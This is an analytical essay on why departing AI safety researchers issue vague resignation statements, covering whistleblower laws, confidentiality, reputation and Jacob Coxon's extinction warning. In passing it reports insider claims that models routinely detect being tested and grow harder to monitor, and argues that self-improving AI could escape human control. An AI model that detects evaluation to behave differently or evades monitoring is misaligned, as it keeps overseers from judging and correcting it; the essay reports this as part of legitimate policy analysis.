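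California's advanced AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and comes closest to addressing the signatories' complaint that existing laws covered only illegal acts. The statute, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from disclosing information about serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not cover disclosures to the public or to outside evaluators such as METR.

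The danger has to be very large to count as a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines one as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

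SB 53's protections also depend on an employee's job. The act protects all employees who report that a company has violated it, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. But only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected if they report a catastrophic risk when no law has been broken. An engineer who trains models might not qualify. Contractors are not covered because legislators removed them from the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

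Ines would probably qualify while she worked at the company. If she believed that the model behind the 41 hacking tasks could carry out a billion-dollar attack on its own, she could take the score to the Attorney General, and her confidentiality agreement could not stop her. SB 53 would not protect her if she published the score. Its protection is also less certain for someone who has already left, since the text refers to employees.

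Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop people from telling the SEC about possible securities violations. The SEC has enforced the rule against both privately held and listed companies. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke it.

A safety problem can become a securities matter if a company misleads investors about it. Staff of listed companies may then also have protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Google's staff could already rely on the act, and Anthropic's staff should have been able to since the company listed in November 2026.

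Two American court rulings limit how far these laws protect people who go public. In 2011, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two Boeing auditors who had talked to a Seattle newspaper, because Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to federal agencies, Congress and supervisors but not leaks to the press. In 2018, the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

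British law gives more protection to public statements. A worker can report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no one has broken the law, and can in some cases tell the press or the public. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must act reasonably in the circumstances. Normally, she must also have already told her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up if she did. The law relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures.

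British courts also require a protected disclosure to contain information, and the Court of Appeal held in 2018 that this means enough specific facts to tend to show one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. "The leadership is reckless" would almost certainly not qualify, but the sentence with the date and the test score might. A researcher in London who deletes the facts to be safe may therefore lose legal protection.

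The European Union's rules follow a similar order. An employee who has reported a breach of certain EU laws to the authorities can go public if the authorities take no appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that the authorities would not deal with the problem. Since August 2026, these protections have covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. They mainly help people who work in the EU, but most of the famous departures have been in California or London.

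The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill was still waiting for a vote in August 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had put nearly identical protections into an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the proposal its best chance so far.

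The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, a much lower threshold than 50 casualties or $1 billion. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the Hugging Face attack. If an employee had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body, it is unclear whether existing law would have protected them. The bill would make that much clearer.

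The bill before the U.S. Congress would not protect a departure statement, though. It covers reports made inside the company or to regulators, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress. AIWI, which campaigns for AI whistleblowers, wants it to cover public disclosure too when other reports have failed or the danger is imminent.

| Law | What the report must be about | Can it protect a public post? |
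|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | No |
| US securities laws | Securities violations | No |
| UK whistleblowing law | Crimes, broken legal duties, dangers to health or safety, and a few other subjects | Yes, under strict conditions |
| EU rules | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | Yes, usually after a report to the authorities |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Violations, or a substantial and specific danger | No |

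A researcher in California can therefore legally tell the Attorney General something she must leave out of her post. If the post is vague, readers can't tell whether she has already made a full report to someone else.

### Alex Turner's essay

The comparison case of Alex Turner counts against the confidentiality explanation. Google DeepMind surely required him to keep its information confidential, yet his 2026 essay about leaving is full of detail.

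Turner is careful about whose words he quotes. He reprints his own email to three chief executives within Google and a message he posted in an internal discussion channel. He quotes the employees' petition only where The New York Times had already quoted it. He describes private conversations briefly and warns readers, "You can't verify my characterizations, so weight them accordingly."

For example, Turner wanted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to resign if Google signed the Pentagon contract, and the two had lunch in March 2026. Turner says that Dean didn't take up his suggestion of heading a review body for military contracts, but reveals nothing else about the conversation. He then argues from public facts: Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, Google signed the contract, and Dean stayed. Turner also guesses that Dean never threatened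 to leave, since he thinks a threat would have led to some binding restrictions in the contract.

That inference is weaker than a first-hand account. Dean might have made the threat and failed, or Google might have known that he wouldn't carry it out. But readers can see how Turner reached his conclusion and can disagree with it.

Turner also gives surprisingly little technical detail. He argues that nobody with suitable training will monitor Google's AI for deception once it runs in a classified military data centre. He cites Google's published safety framework and general rules for classified computing as support, and calls his account of how Google would install the system "my guess". A well-informed outsider could have written this part of the essay, though Turner may not have known more, since few people work on classified systems.

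He did publish some non-public information that Google might have considered confidential, including his message in the internal channel and senior management's assurance that Google wouldn't sign. Neither looks like a trade secret, because a competitor could gain little from either. Suing him would also have drawn more attention to the essay.

Turner's essay therefore fits the confidentiality explanation better than it first appears to. His details are mostly about his own actions and a contract that newspapers had already reported, and he gives no unpublished test results. But he also shows how much a writer can include without such results. Ines could do the same by writing that she sent a proposal to two senior leaders in March and that neither replied. Her readers would know when she objected and how the company responded, and she would reveal nothing about the model.

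Sharma could perhaps have done the same with his two internal documents, but Turner had an easier subject. The press was already covering the contract, and his proposal made sense without any background from inside Google. He has published a version of it that any AI company could use. Sharma's documents may have been hard to describe without explaining how Anthropic worked.

### Whether writers are most specific about public decisions

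If confidentiality is a major reason for vagueness, departing researchers are likely to be most specific about decisions that the company or the press has already made public. The duty usually doesn't cover these decisions, and information stops being a trade secret once it is generally known.

Several statements fit this prediction. Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson relied largely on public facts in their essays, and Sofia Liguori named two government contracts that had been public for months or years. Sharma's criticism is far vaguer and seems to refer to matters inside Anthropic.

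Some departing researchers did say things that were new to the public. Jan Leike described a shortage of computing power that OpenAI had not announced, Kokotajlo made a claim about Microsoft, and William Saunders testified to the Senate about OpenAI's weak security. But none of the three published a document or a test result.

The prediction could also come true for reasons unrelated to confidentiality. Newspaper editors prefer claims they can check, and readers care more about a product they use than about an internal test. Public decisions may cause more resignations, since an employee who has argued against a contract for months has less reason to stay once the company signs it. Hitzig might have written the same essay even if OpenAI had released her from every promise of confidentiality.

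Comparing what a researcher tells different audiences provides better evidence. If confidentiality is the main obstacle, a researcher who is vague in public should be more specific with an authority that can legally receive the information. Saunders's move from "No comment" to detailed Senate testimony fits this pattern, although the end of OpenAI's ban on criticism could also explain it. Most reports to regulators stay private, so outsiders can't make this comparison for Sharma or the others.

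## Reputation and ties with colleagues who stay

A researcher who has sold all her shares and never promised not to criticise her former employer may still have to work in the same small field as the people she would be criticising, and some of them may be her friends. These reasons for tact don't depend on a contract, so her former employer can't remove them by waiving one.

### Four motives and the wording they predict

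People often describe tactful resignations as "not burning bridges", a phrase that covers at least four motives. These motives would lead Ines, the invented researcher, to write different things.

Ines may want to protect her career. Few organisations employ AI safety researchers, and many of the alternatives to the big companies, such as outside evaluators and policy groups, need the companies' cooperation. Forum users who looked through a list of former OpenAI staff counted at least 12 working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations. If Ines is worried about her next job, she will thank the executives as well as her team, because executives give references. She will give a reason for leaving that blames nobody, and she won't criticise other AI companies either, since one of them might hire her.

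Ines may want to avoid a public fight, including a defamation claim. American law protects opinions, and a famous executive who sues usually has to show that the writer knew a statement was false or seriously doubted it. A little-known manager has an easier case. In England, a writer who relies on the truth of a statement has to prove it. "The leadership is reckless" is probably an opinion, but "the head of testing hid the score" is a factual claim about an identifiable person, and Ines might need confidential documents to defend it. If this is her motive, we should expect her to give opinions about large groups, and perhaps to criticize famous people but not obscure ones. She would have no particular reason to praise anyone.

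After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, critics disputed how long he had worked there and pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had quoted him in an article published 18 minutes before his own post, the blogger paddo writes in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Neither point had much to do with whether he was right, but anyone planning a similar post could see how closely critics would scrutinize its author.

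A departing researcher who wants to spare her friends may praise her own team and leave out the names of close colleagues, even if they shared in a bad decision. She would have much less reason to protect a chief executive she hardly knew. Greg Smith's 2012 essay about leaving the bank Goldman Sachs, which the British Psychological Society mentions in a summary of research on resignations, follows this pattern. Smith named the chief executive and president when he wrote that they might have lost hold of the bank's culture, but he didn't name the five managing directors he had seen call their clients "muppets".

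Or a departing researcher may want to preserve the influence of the safety staff who stay. They will have to ask the same executives for computing power and for more time before launches. If she repeats what these colleagues told her, they may lose the executives' trust or even be fired, which OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 made easier to imagine. If this is her motive, we would expect her to praise the safety team, appeal to the people who remain, and make complaints that strengthen their case. In his 2024 thread, Jan Leike praised his team, complained that it was short of computing power, and told OpenAI's employees, "I am counting on you."

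All four motives give Ines a reason to leave out her close colleagues' names, so the omission is poor evidence for any one motive. Whom she praises is more informative. If she thanks only her own team, she is probably thinking of her friends or their work, whereas warm praise for the chief executive would fit career worries better.

### Resignation as exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond to a declining organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain in the hope of changing it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave and therefore more likely to complain first.

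Hirschman developed the idea after wondering why Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways had lost the people most likely to complain. An AI company could lose its strongest internal critics in the same way if the researchers who care most about safety leave first. A researcher who expects this has good reason to help those who stay.

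In Hirschman's terms, a polite public resignation may be exit alone or exit combined with voice, which is an attempt to bring about change. William Saunders's first announcement, which gave no reason for leaving, was almost pure exit. Zoë Hitzig's essay was both, because it objected to a decision and proposed alternatives. Mrinank Sharma's letter is harder to classify, because he is plainly troubled but doesn't ask Anthropic to change anything.

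Hirschman also noticed that leaving an organization doesn't always let people escape its effects. Parents who move their child out of a poor state school still live among the people it educates. Similarly, a safety researcher who leaves an AI company still lives in a world with its models, so she may well want to keep influencing the company from outside.

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leaders on their readiness for AGI until October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said that he could do more about AI policy from outside the industry. He had already told the executives and the board "a fair amount" about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were, and he planned to speak up again from outside. The departure essay he published in between was mild by comparison.

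Tact can help someone in Brundage's position, because the people inside remain willing to listen, but it also gives up some pressure. Hirschman thought complaints work better when an organisation fears losing the person complaining. Ines has already resigned, so she can no longer threaten to leave, and most of her remaining influence comes from what she might say in public.

### How people leave ordinary jobs

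Tactful resignations are normal in other workplaces. In *Saying Goodbye*, the management researchers Klotz and Bolino (2016) sorted resignations into seven styles. According to Big Think, they drew on 53 students' accounts of leaving a full-time job and an online survey of 423 people who had resigned within the past year. The most common style, at 31 percent, was "by the book", in which employees give the usual notice and tell a supervisor why they are leaving. *Is breaking up hard to do?*, a study that found the same seven styles in people's resignation stories, describes a "perfunctory" resignation as terser, with no reason given. Other styles include "grateful goodbyes" and "bridge burning".

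According to *7 Ways People Quit Their Jobs*, from the human resources association SHRM, managers disliked perfunctory resignations as well as bridge burning. Bolino suggested that employers may feel unfairly treated when someone leaves without giving a reason. So if Ines cares mainly about her reputation with managers, she should give an inoffensive reason, like that of the two Anthropic researchers who left in early 2026 to "start something new". Sharma's letter hints at a serious reason without giving it, which looks like a poor way to protect a career, though he was planning to study poetry and may not have been trying to protect one.

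Even people who give a reason for leaving don't always give the real one. Klotz and Bolino have written that "a large percentage of employees are not candid" in exit interviews (quoted in Advisory Board, 2019). In a study published in 1985, Joseph Zarandona and Michael Camuso compared the reasons employees gave when they left a company with the reasons the same people gave 18 months later. The share who blamed pay and benefits fell from 38 to 12 percent, while the share who blamed their supervisors rose from 4 to 24 percent.

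If the later answers were the honest ones, many people had first complained about money when their real complaint was about a person. Readers suspect something similar when a departing AI researcher blames "the industry". But memories also change in 18 months, and a few people may have decided only afterwards that their boss was the problem.

Research on employees who keep concerns to themselves helps to separate the motives. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85 percent could recall at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. Their reasons included fear of being seen as a troublemaker or something similar (30 percent), fear of damaging a relationship (27.5 percent), a belief that speaking up would be useless (25 percent), fear of punishment (22.5 percent) and worry about harming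 someone else (20 percent). With only 40 people, these differences mean little, but concern for relationships was evidently at least as common as fear of punishment.

Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan found in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (2021) that employees' decisions to speak up depended more on whether they thought it would have an effect, while their decisions to hold back depended more on whether they felt safe. The same employee can therefore do a lot of both. A departure statement that warns of catastrophe but names nobody would be a good example.

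These studies mostly concern what employees tell their bosses in private. A post that millions of people may read probably gives a departing researcher more reason to consider how it will affect friends who stay. But fear of the boss should matter less to someone who has already left, particularly if other companies want to hire her. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after publicly criticising OpenAI, so criticising one AI company doesn't rule out a job at a competitor.

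Klotz told Oregon State University that quitting gives people "a chance to even the score if you feel like you've been treated badly". Safety researchers, however, mostly object to what a company may do to the world, and many seem to have liked their managers. They may have no personal grievance even if they think the company is dangerous, which makes their politeness less puzzling.

### What former researchers say about their tact

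First-hand explanations are scarce, and they support some of the four motives much better than others.

Brundage comes closest to explaining how ties with colleagues affect what a researcher says. He wrote that it was "difficult to be impartial about an organization" while working closely with its people every day, and that he was sure there had been some bias in his analysis. He gave this as a reason for leaving, but the same bias could have affected his farewell. He wrote it in his last week at OpenAI, and in it he thanked his managers, the people he had managed and "countless brilliant colleagues".

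His essay also shows that he valued the staff who remained. He wrote that OpenAI was a particularly good place to work on safety, and that everyone there should take seriously how their actions affected its culture. He was helping Joshua Achiam, who was building a new team there, take over some of his projects. This is consistent with wanting to preserve his colleagues' influence, but he doesn't say that he left anything out for their sake, so that motive is an inference.

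He gave one reason, in passing, for keeping his detailed criticism out of the essay. He described the executives and the board as "the audience of my advice". An adviser may reasonably think that a list of gaps should go to the people who can close them. In public he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI, and he added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

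Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher who worked for Brundage, resigned in November 2024. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quotes his message to colleagues, in which he said he had "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months" that had made it harder to trust that his work would benefit the world. He didn't say which events, but those twelve months began around the time of Sam Altman's removal and return. He also said he had "really enjoyed" working at OpenAI and hoped his colleagues would handle the rising stakes with integrity.

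Ngo was blunter in a later forum discussion, where he wrote that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leadership had been a significant factor in his leaving. His earlier message had raised this only as unanswered questions. He hasn't explained the change, but his colleagues would probably have been less receptive to an appeal to their integrity if he had also attacked the people they worked for.

Alex Turner, a comparison case because he left Google DeepMind over military work, is the most direct about a choice he made for other people's sake. He chose not to quote their private words without permission, but he did criticise well-known executives by name, so his tact protected confidences more than reputations.

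Daniel Kokotajlo's admission that media attention scared him a bit is also some evidence that departing researchers stay vague to avoid a public fight. The idea that they fear a defamation claim is mostly a guess, but a sensible one, since a lawyer who read a draft would probably raise the risk.

The evidence for the career motive also consists largely of outsiders' guesses. This isn't a strong reason to doubt it, because few people would publicly admit to softening a warning about human extinction to get a better job. But outsiders often guess at another explanation first. When Saunders, who posts as William_S (2024), declined to explain why he was writing about his resignation, a reader presumed he had signed an agreement he was forbidden to mention.

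Some former employees have been far more critical in private. The AI researcher and commentator Gary Marcus spoke, almost entirely off the record, to three people who had left OpenAI since Altman's return in November 2023. They told him that the company had broken promises and that they had lost faith in its commitment to safety and in Altman personally. So at least some former staff had a complaint about Altman that they chose not to make under their own names. Marcus mentions "economic and legal pressure" on Saunders, the one who agreed to speak openly, which suggests that friendship and reputation were not the only reasons for the others' caution.

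### The Anthropic researchers who supported Coxon

When Coxon left, he accused both his employers of gambling with people's lives, and within a day two senior Anthropic researchers had publicly supported him. At first glance, this suggests that fears about how colleagues will react are exaggerated.

Colleagues who stayed supported only part of what Jacob Coxon had written. His post said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger's "Jacob is correct here" was about the belief. In the same reply, which Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces, he added, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best." He also admitted the lack of a plan for superintelligence, so this was qualified praise, but it comes close to contradicting the charge of irresponsibility.

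Samuel Marks named no colleague and no decision at Anthropic, where he works. He called Coxon's thread "very worth reading" and then described the danger in five points, nearly all about "AI developers" in general. He wrote that they continue despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. He said the plan, insofar as there is one, is to make AIs good enough at alignment to align their successors better than people can align today's models. He also said that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and explained that he works at Anthropic because he hopes to make the worst outcomes less likely.

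Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, went further and called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Julie Steele, of OpenAI's safety team, wrote that she also thought the industry needed to slow down. Like Marks, she was speaking in a personal capacity.

Coxon made it fairly easy for his former colleagues to agree with him. Nolan quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized" what was at stake, whereas he thought Anthropic's staff understood it well and were trapped in a race. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he never called the companies' safety work fake. His most personal charge was that many executives and senior researchers sounded sensible in the press and frightened in private, but he didn't name them. If he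 had named Hubinger or Marks, they would have had to confirm or deny a private conversation. Instead, they could volunteer their fears and look honest.

The idea was also already respectable inside the companies. Anthropic's co-founders were among the signatories of the July 2026 letter on pacing AI, as Lichtenberg notes. Five days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CNN interview that he mostly agreed with Coxon. paddo argues that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, because he still planned to keep building. Hubinger and Marks spoke before he did, so they took more of a risk, but they could reasonably have expected him to sympathise.

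Each person who speaks also makes it safer for the next person to speak. Lichtenberg warns that such a cascade can make agreement look wider than it is, because people copy a view that seems popular. The researchers who agreed with Coxon were visible, and any who thought he had treated Anthropic unfairly had good reason to keep quiet that week.

Still, Hubinger and Marks were willing to be frank when supporting him could have harmed their company and a great deal of money was at stake. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science and technology advisers, demanded that Anthropic's stock-market listing be paused until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

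So a researcher can issue a very harsh warning about the whole industry and keep her colleagues' support. Colleagues would probably find it much harder to endorse criticism of a named person. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 and said that he had not been consistently candid, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. The comparison is rough, because the board gave them almost no evidence and the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. But unlike Coxon's former colleagues, they had to choose between a colleague and his accusers.

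### When the praise is sincere

Departing researchers may also praise their colleagues because they like and admire them. They have often spent years working on hard problems with clever people who share their worries, so most of them probably leave with some affection for those people.

Specific praise is harder to dismiss as politeness. Rosie Campbell, who worked closely with Brundage and left OpenAI soon after him, told colleagues she was glad the company had supported neglected and slightly weird policy work. Someone who only wanted a reference probably wouldn't have called the work slightly weird. Ngo's enjoyment of his job is believable too, and it doesn't conflict with what he later wrote about the leadership, since people can enjoy a job while distrusting those in charge.

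Sincere praise can still be mistaken. Brundage's remark about bias applies here, because a researcher who has worked beside a colleague for years may find it hard to see that colleague's part in a bad decision. Her praise is good evidence that her colleagues are able and kind, but much weaker evidence about how the company decides whether to release a model, which may depend on executives she rarely met.

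According to Marks, developers who understand the danger keep going because of commercial incentives and the fear that someone worse will get there first. A researcher who believes this can admire almost everyone she worked with and still think they are doing something terribly dangerous, and she may have no culprit to name.

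## Statements that are general because the objection is general

A departing researcher may also have no incident to report. Contract clauses, equity, confidentiality and tact can explain a vague statement only if she has details to hold back. If she objects to what the company is trying to do, a general statement may express her whole objection.

### Four kinds of general objection

Ines, the invented researcher, could write "The company is not acting responsibly" for several reasons that involve no decisive event.

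A departing researcher may object to the company's whole strategy. If she thinks nobody should build an AI system more capable than people until someone knows how to control it, she will object even to launches where the staff followed every rule. Steven Adler's warning about the race between AI labs reads like this kind of objection. Most of the evidence for such objections is public, because companies announce what they are trying to build.

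A departing researcher may be making a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's doubts about OpenAI, for example, were about how it would behave once AGI was near. A forecaster can't report an incident that hasn't happened yet, but she should be able to say what led her to expect it.

A departing researcher may be objecting to small decisions that added up. Suppose her company used to test each model for 30 days, then cut two more days before each of ten launches, leaving 10. No single cut would seem worth resigning over. But she could still report the total, unless her confidentiality duty covered the figures. This kind of objection therefore helps explain why a statement describes no single incident, but it is a weaker explanation for why the statement leaves out facts.

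Or Ines may have had mixed reasons, such as being exhausted, wanting to live nearer her parents, and worrying about AI. The worry interests the public most, so she may give it more weight in her statement than it had in her decision. Mrinank Sharma, who hoped to study poetry, may have been in roughly this position.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic is the best-documented case of a general objection. His objection combined a complaint about strategy with a forecast. He is a comparison case because he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, rather than safety. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that he had moved from OpenAI earlier in 2026 because Anthropic was known for its safety work. On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned, and he left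 the industry.

Critics questioned how much Coxon could have learned at Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised by "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". Coxon told Axios he had been there for four months, while paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. The difference matters if he was claiming to have seen misconduct at Anthropic, but much less if he was objecting to the whole race, since he could have formed that view during his years at OpenAI.

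### The thread, claim by claim

Coxon wrote seven posts. These are their main claims:

| Claim | Is it specific? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies are racing to build self-improving superintelligence | Yes | Largely, from their announcements |
| "Neither company is acting responsibly" | No | Only with an agreed standard |
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Partly; a date, but no names or probability | Partly, by asking them |
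| Executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private | Partly; no names | Only if those involved speak |
| OpenAI's staff have not "deeply internalized" the stakes | No | Hardly |
| Anthropic's staff race because they think nobody else will act responsibly | Yes | Yes, against company policy |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power | Partly; no date | Only later |
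| No other human activity is this dangerous | Yes | No; it depends on disputed probabilities |
| A private company should not launch the "endgame" from its Slack | Yes | No; it is a moral judgement |
| The remedy may include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities | Yes | It is a proposal |

Coxon's description of Anthropic's reasoning is the best supported. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks of its models. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. Coxon attributed almost exactly this reasoning to its staff.

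The claim about racing also has good support. Nolan reports that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. But The Straits Times reports that OpenAI had halted training for two weeks in August and resumed it under tighter controls, so Coxon's phrase "racing straight to" superintelligence is a bit too strong.

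Many AI researchers clearly think AI could kill everyone, but the evidence that they expect this by about 2030, Coxon's deadline, is weaker. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was for the next decade, which runs to 2036. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 percent, but that figure isn't a forecast for the end of this decade either.

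Gizmodo's *‘The People Building AI Earnestly Believe That It Could Kill Us All’* objected to the comparison with other human activities, noting that the country with the largest nuclear arsenal was at war and that people were still emitting greenhouse gases. Coxon's comparison holds only if his view of the risk from AI is right, so it adds no evidence of its own.

### What Coxon told interviewers

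Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He mentioned skipping "steps in the oversight process" as an example. So his charge of cutting corners at Anthropic was a prediction based on an argument about competition.

He said he left because of the pressure to win, combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor. He described models detecting that they are being tested as "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. These are observations from inside the company, but he didn't link them to a particular model, meeting or decision.

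He was clearer about his standard in the Wall Street Journal interview. To Vima's text reports that he found Anthropic's safety efforts earnest but believed no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people across many tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He said colleagues were using words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", and Anthropic's staff discussed their models' powerful capabilities in a Slack channel. He thought it "kind of insane" that this was happening on engineers' laptops in San Francisco rather than in a desert bunker, like the Manhattan Project.

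### How people received it

Coxon's opening post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to paddo, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Sharma's reached roughly a million in its first two days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, because the public had turned against data centres during 2026, and warns that the size of an audience is not evidence that a claim is true.

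Most views of Coxon's thread were of the opening post, in which he made his accusation without explaining it. By about 10 September, that post had more than 150 million views. His later post about what AI developers believe, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), had 24.1 million. Many people may therefore have judged the thread by its most general part.

Anthropic did not comment at first. It later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", in a statement that paddo calls boilerplate. The statement didn't really answer Coxon, because he had never said its safeguards were worse than anyone else's. OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets.

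Dario Amodei gave a better answer in an essay on 12 September. He called for the industry to slow down, with outside evaluators and a waiver of competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary. The general accusation therefore led to a specific disagreement about whether a company may keep improving its models while it waits for others to agree to slow down.

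Several journalists wanted evidence of misconduct. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, called Coxon's post "vague, with no proof". She wanted emails, screenshots, or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and said he had neither proposed legislation nor named leaders who should step down. She overlooks his suggestion of a temporary ban, though he didn't say who should impose it or how. Forlini also quotes Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy". She also quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company.

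Krietzberg's description is accurate as far as Anthropic is concerned, but whether it is a criticism depends on what Coxon was trying to show.

Other critics rejected the warning itself. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the security writer Hamiel (2026) called the claim about extinction "absolutely preposterous". An email showing that an executive had ignored a test result would probably not change Hamiel's mind.

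### When a missing incident is a gap

Coxon's reasoning, put together from the thread and the interviews, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that surpasses people and improves itself could escape human control and kill everyone.
2. Nobody yet knows how to prevent this reliably.
3. OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to build such a system.
4. It is irresponsible to do so without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.
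5. So neither company is acting responsibly.

None of these steps depends on a secret incident. The hacks by AI models during the summer of 2026 made the danger easier to believe, but they were already public. Hubinger had admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and the companies' own announcements supported the claim about racing. The fourth step is a moral judgement, which screenshots can't prove. Lorenz asked for "specific instances of that negligence", but in Coxon's view the whole project is negligent, and would be even if every employee followed the company's rules.

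A general accusation can be precise. "These companies are trying to build something that neither knows how to control" covers all their work on superintelligence, yet a company could refute it by showing that it has a method of control or has stopped trying to build it. "Something happened in March that worried me" is about a single event but is much vaguer. If the general accusation is true, the problem it describes is also more serious than most incidents, because replacing an executive or delaying a launch would not solve it.

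A statement that describes no incident leaves a gap when its accusation depends on one. If Ines writes that her company's leaders hide test results, she is accusing them of particular acts, so readers should want at least one example. Leike's reference to a "breaking point" leaves a similar gap, because he implies that something brought the disagreement to a crisis.

Coxon's sentence "Neither company is acting responsibly" has a different gap, because it doesn't specify a standard of responsibility. If acting responsibly means following one's own safety rules, his testimony to Axios is mildly favourable to Anthropic. If it means behaving better than the rivals who would otherwise take the company's place, Anthropic could also qualify, provided it is right about its rivals. Anthropic fails the standard Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal, however careful it is. Readers can therefore accept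 all his facts and still reject his conclusion, and most of the serious argument between him and Anthropic is about that fourth step.

General language can also protect a weak claim from refutation, which is a better objection than the complaint about screenshots. "Could kill us all by the end of the decade" will not have been false if everyone is alive in 2031. The word "could" also covers very different levels of risk. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction*, objects that warnings like these don't define the danger precisely, and uses a standard formula to show what a claim about risk should contain:

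Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Here hazard is the probability of the dangerous event, exposure is the value of what is at stake, and vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. Coxon's phrase "us all" gives the exposure, about 8 billion people now alive, and "kill" implies total vulnerability. But he leaves out the probability. His "could" is equally true if the probability is 10 percent, which means 800 million expected deaths, or 0.1 percent, which means 8 million.

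Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, accepts that Coxon's wording is conditional, but argues that a credible forecast should include its assumptions and the observations that would change it. A writer who leaves out both can't be shown to have been wrong, but can still claim to have been right if something goes wrong.

The best reply is that this objection applies much more to Coxon's probability and date than to his charge against the companies. A working plan for controlling superintelligence would refute the second step, and a real halt would refute the third. He also told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already", which is sooner than 2030 but also hedged. Proof that an executive ignored a warning would show carelessness, but readers still wouldn't know whether the chance of extinction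 was 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Coxon could have answered this objection without revealing company secrets by giving his own estimate and saying what would lower it.

### Two researchers and one sentence

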